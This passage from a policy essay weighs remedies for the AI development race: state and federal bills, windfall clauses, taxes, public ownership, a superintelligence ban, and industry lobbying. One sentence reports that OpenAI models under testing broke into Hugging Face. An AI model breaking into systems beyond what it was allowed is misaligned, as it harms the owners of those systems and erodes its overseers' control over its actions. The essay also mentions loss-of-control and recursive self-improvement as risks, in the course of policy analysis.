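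The two state laws mainly produce information. At the rate Anthropic was earning in the third quarter of 2026, it takes in $1 million in less than ten minutes, so the fines alone won't change what it does. The laws can still matter if a court or a customer can act on a published framework or an incident report. A European fine of 3% of annual revenue would come to about $2 billion at the same rate, which is enough to justify spending a good deal on precautions. The European Commission has been able to impose such fines on these developers only since August 2026.

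Among the federal proposals, the MONITOR Act goes further than the FRONTIER Act because a company would have to show that a model is acceptable before selling it. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a similar system, modelled on aircraft testing. Outside testers would check for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

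Approval before release comes too late for some of these dangers. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were still being tested. A company waiting for approval could also keep using its unreleased model to build the next one. The SAFE AI Act is better suited to both problems, because government evaluators would already be inside the company and the government could limit the pace of development. It is the only one of the three that addresses both the harm that companies don't pay for and the reward for speed.

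None of these rules does much about a chatbot that flatters people because they like being flattered, or a company that lawfully replaces its staff, and Amodei's list of tests omits both. In his essay, he suggests long-term income support for lasting job losses, paid for by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. This would replace lost wages, but not the political influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose along with those wages.

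### Shrinking the prize

Companies would also race less if winning were worth less. Under a windfall clause, AI companies promise in advance to give away a large share of any enormous profits. Bova and colleagues asked when companies would agree to this out of self-interest. In their version, the promise takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no company loses an advantage by signing first.

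In one of their examples, two companies face a 23% chance of disaster, and each can expect a payoff of 0.58, where winning safely is worth 1. If both promise to give away the whole prize, neither has any reason to cut corners on safety, and the risk falls to zero. The winner then gets only the satisfaction of the donation, so each company is better off making this promise if it values a donated dollar at 58 cents or more. In the most dangerous two-company race that Armstrong and colleagues considered, where the risk is 67%, the threshold is only 17 cents, because companies give up less by making the promise when the race is more dangerous.

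A windfall clause would be hardest to enforce after a company has won the race. Bova and colleagues found that a company would rarely want to abandon the whole arrangement when it learned how strong its rivals were, because the race would become dangerous again. Once the race is over, the winner no longer has that reason to pay, and it may be powerful enough to obstruct the courts. OpenAI's original cap on investors' returns, a mild version of the same idea, did not last. Anthropic's new shareholders would be unlikely to vote for a windfall clause.

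A government could tax the prize without anyone having to sign an agreement. In Gan's model, a tax that took half of the prize and left the three companies' other earnings alone would lower the hurdle for a month's delay from 8.3% to about 5.8%. If the companies instead had to share that half equally, the hurdle would fall to 4.5%, because each company would then gain from a rival's success. Either change would slow the race, but by much less than a common rule would.

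### Changing the owner

Public ownership is the only remedy that directly addresses the sixth premise, that profit itself is the cause. But most of its benefit would come from merging the competitors, and it would bring the dangers of a state-owned developer. It would also be expensive, because the US Constitution requires the government to pay owners fairly for property it takes, and investors value Anthropic alone at more than $1 trillion.

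A minority stake is cheaper but may make matters worse. In August 2025 the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. A government with a similar share of an AI company would profit from its growth, and so would have one more reason not to slow the company down.

International ownership would be the most complete solution if it could be arranged, because it would end the race between states as well as between companies. The United States proposed something like it for nuclear energy in June 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have owned or controlled every dangerous step, from uranium mines to reactors, and no country could have vetoed penalties for violations. The United States wanted to keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The plan had failed by the end of the year,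 and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Each government feared being the one to give up its advantage, and profit played little part in the failure.

### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The ban would constrain profit-driven development by removing the largest potential reward, but companies could still make money from other AI.

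Reason magazine objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would cover systems people already use. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. This is closer to what company leaders say they fear. Amodei wrote that such development should happen "very carefully, if at all". But he noted in June that AI already writes most of the code at the major AI companies. A law would therefore have to distinguish ordinary programming help from AI that improves itself. A ban in one country would also not slow laboratories elsewhere unless their governments agreed to it.

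### Companies that shape the law

All of these remedies depend on governments, and critics of capitalism reply that profitable companies will use their money to weaken any law that threatens their profits. There is good evidence that companies try. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter safety bill in California. Anthropic first opposed the bill and then told the governor that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs", which the AI Now Institute describes as waffling. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed the milder SB 53 a year later. New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but Governor Kathy Hochul and lawmakers agreed to cut both maximums by 90%.

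Companies also write early proposals for AI laws. Khan (2026) reports in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published a plan for a federal law on June 2, 2026, the week Altman met congressional leaders. Anthropic released a legislative proposal the same month and promised to back it with substantial funding.

Much of the industry's money went into the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state rules, raised $125 million in 2025, with Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among its main backers. Meta put $65 million into its own groups. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. In these early figures, the side opposing strict rules had far more money, though AI companies were funding both sides.

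The industry's campaign groups had more money than the pro-safety groups, but Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that they had performed poorly and the pro-safety groups well. It also judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Democrats won both houses of Congress, so the industry's money was not enough to secure a friendly Congress. The results don't show that voters punished candidates for taking that money, because Transformer thought that AI had decided few contests outside some local races and ballot measures.

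Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) helps explain both the weakened bills and the lost elections. He argued that companies usually get their way on technical questions that voters ignore, and lose much of that influence once the public takes an interest. The public is now interested in AI, but voters will probably be less interested in the details that determine whether a law works, such as the size of a fine or the definition of an advanced model.

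Any federal bill the new Congress passes will also need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. If the SAFE AI Act became law in January 2027, most of its measures would not take effect until the middle of 2028, because the draft allows 18 months to set them up, which is as long as the whole takeoff lasts in Gan's racing scenario.
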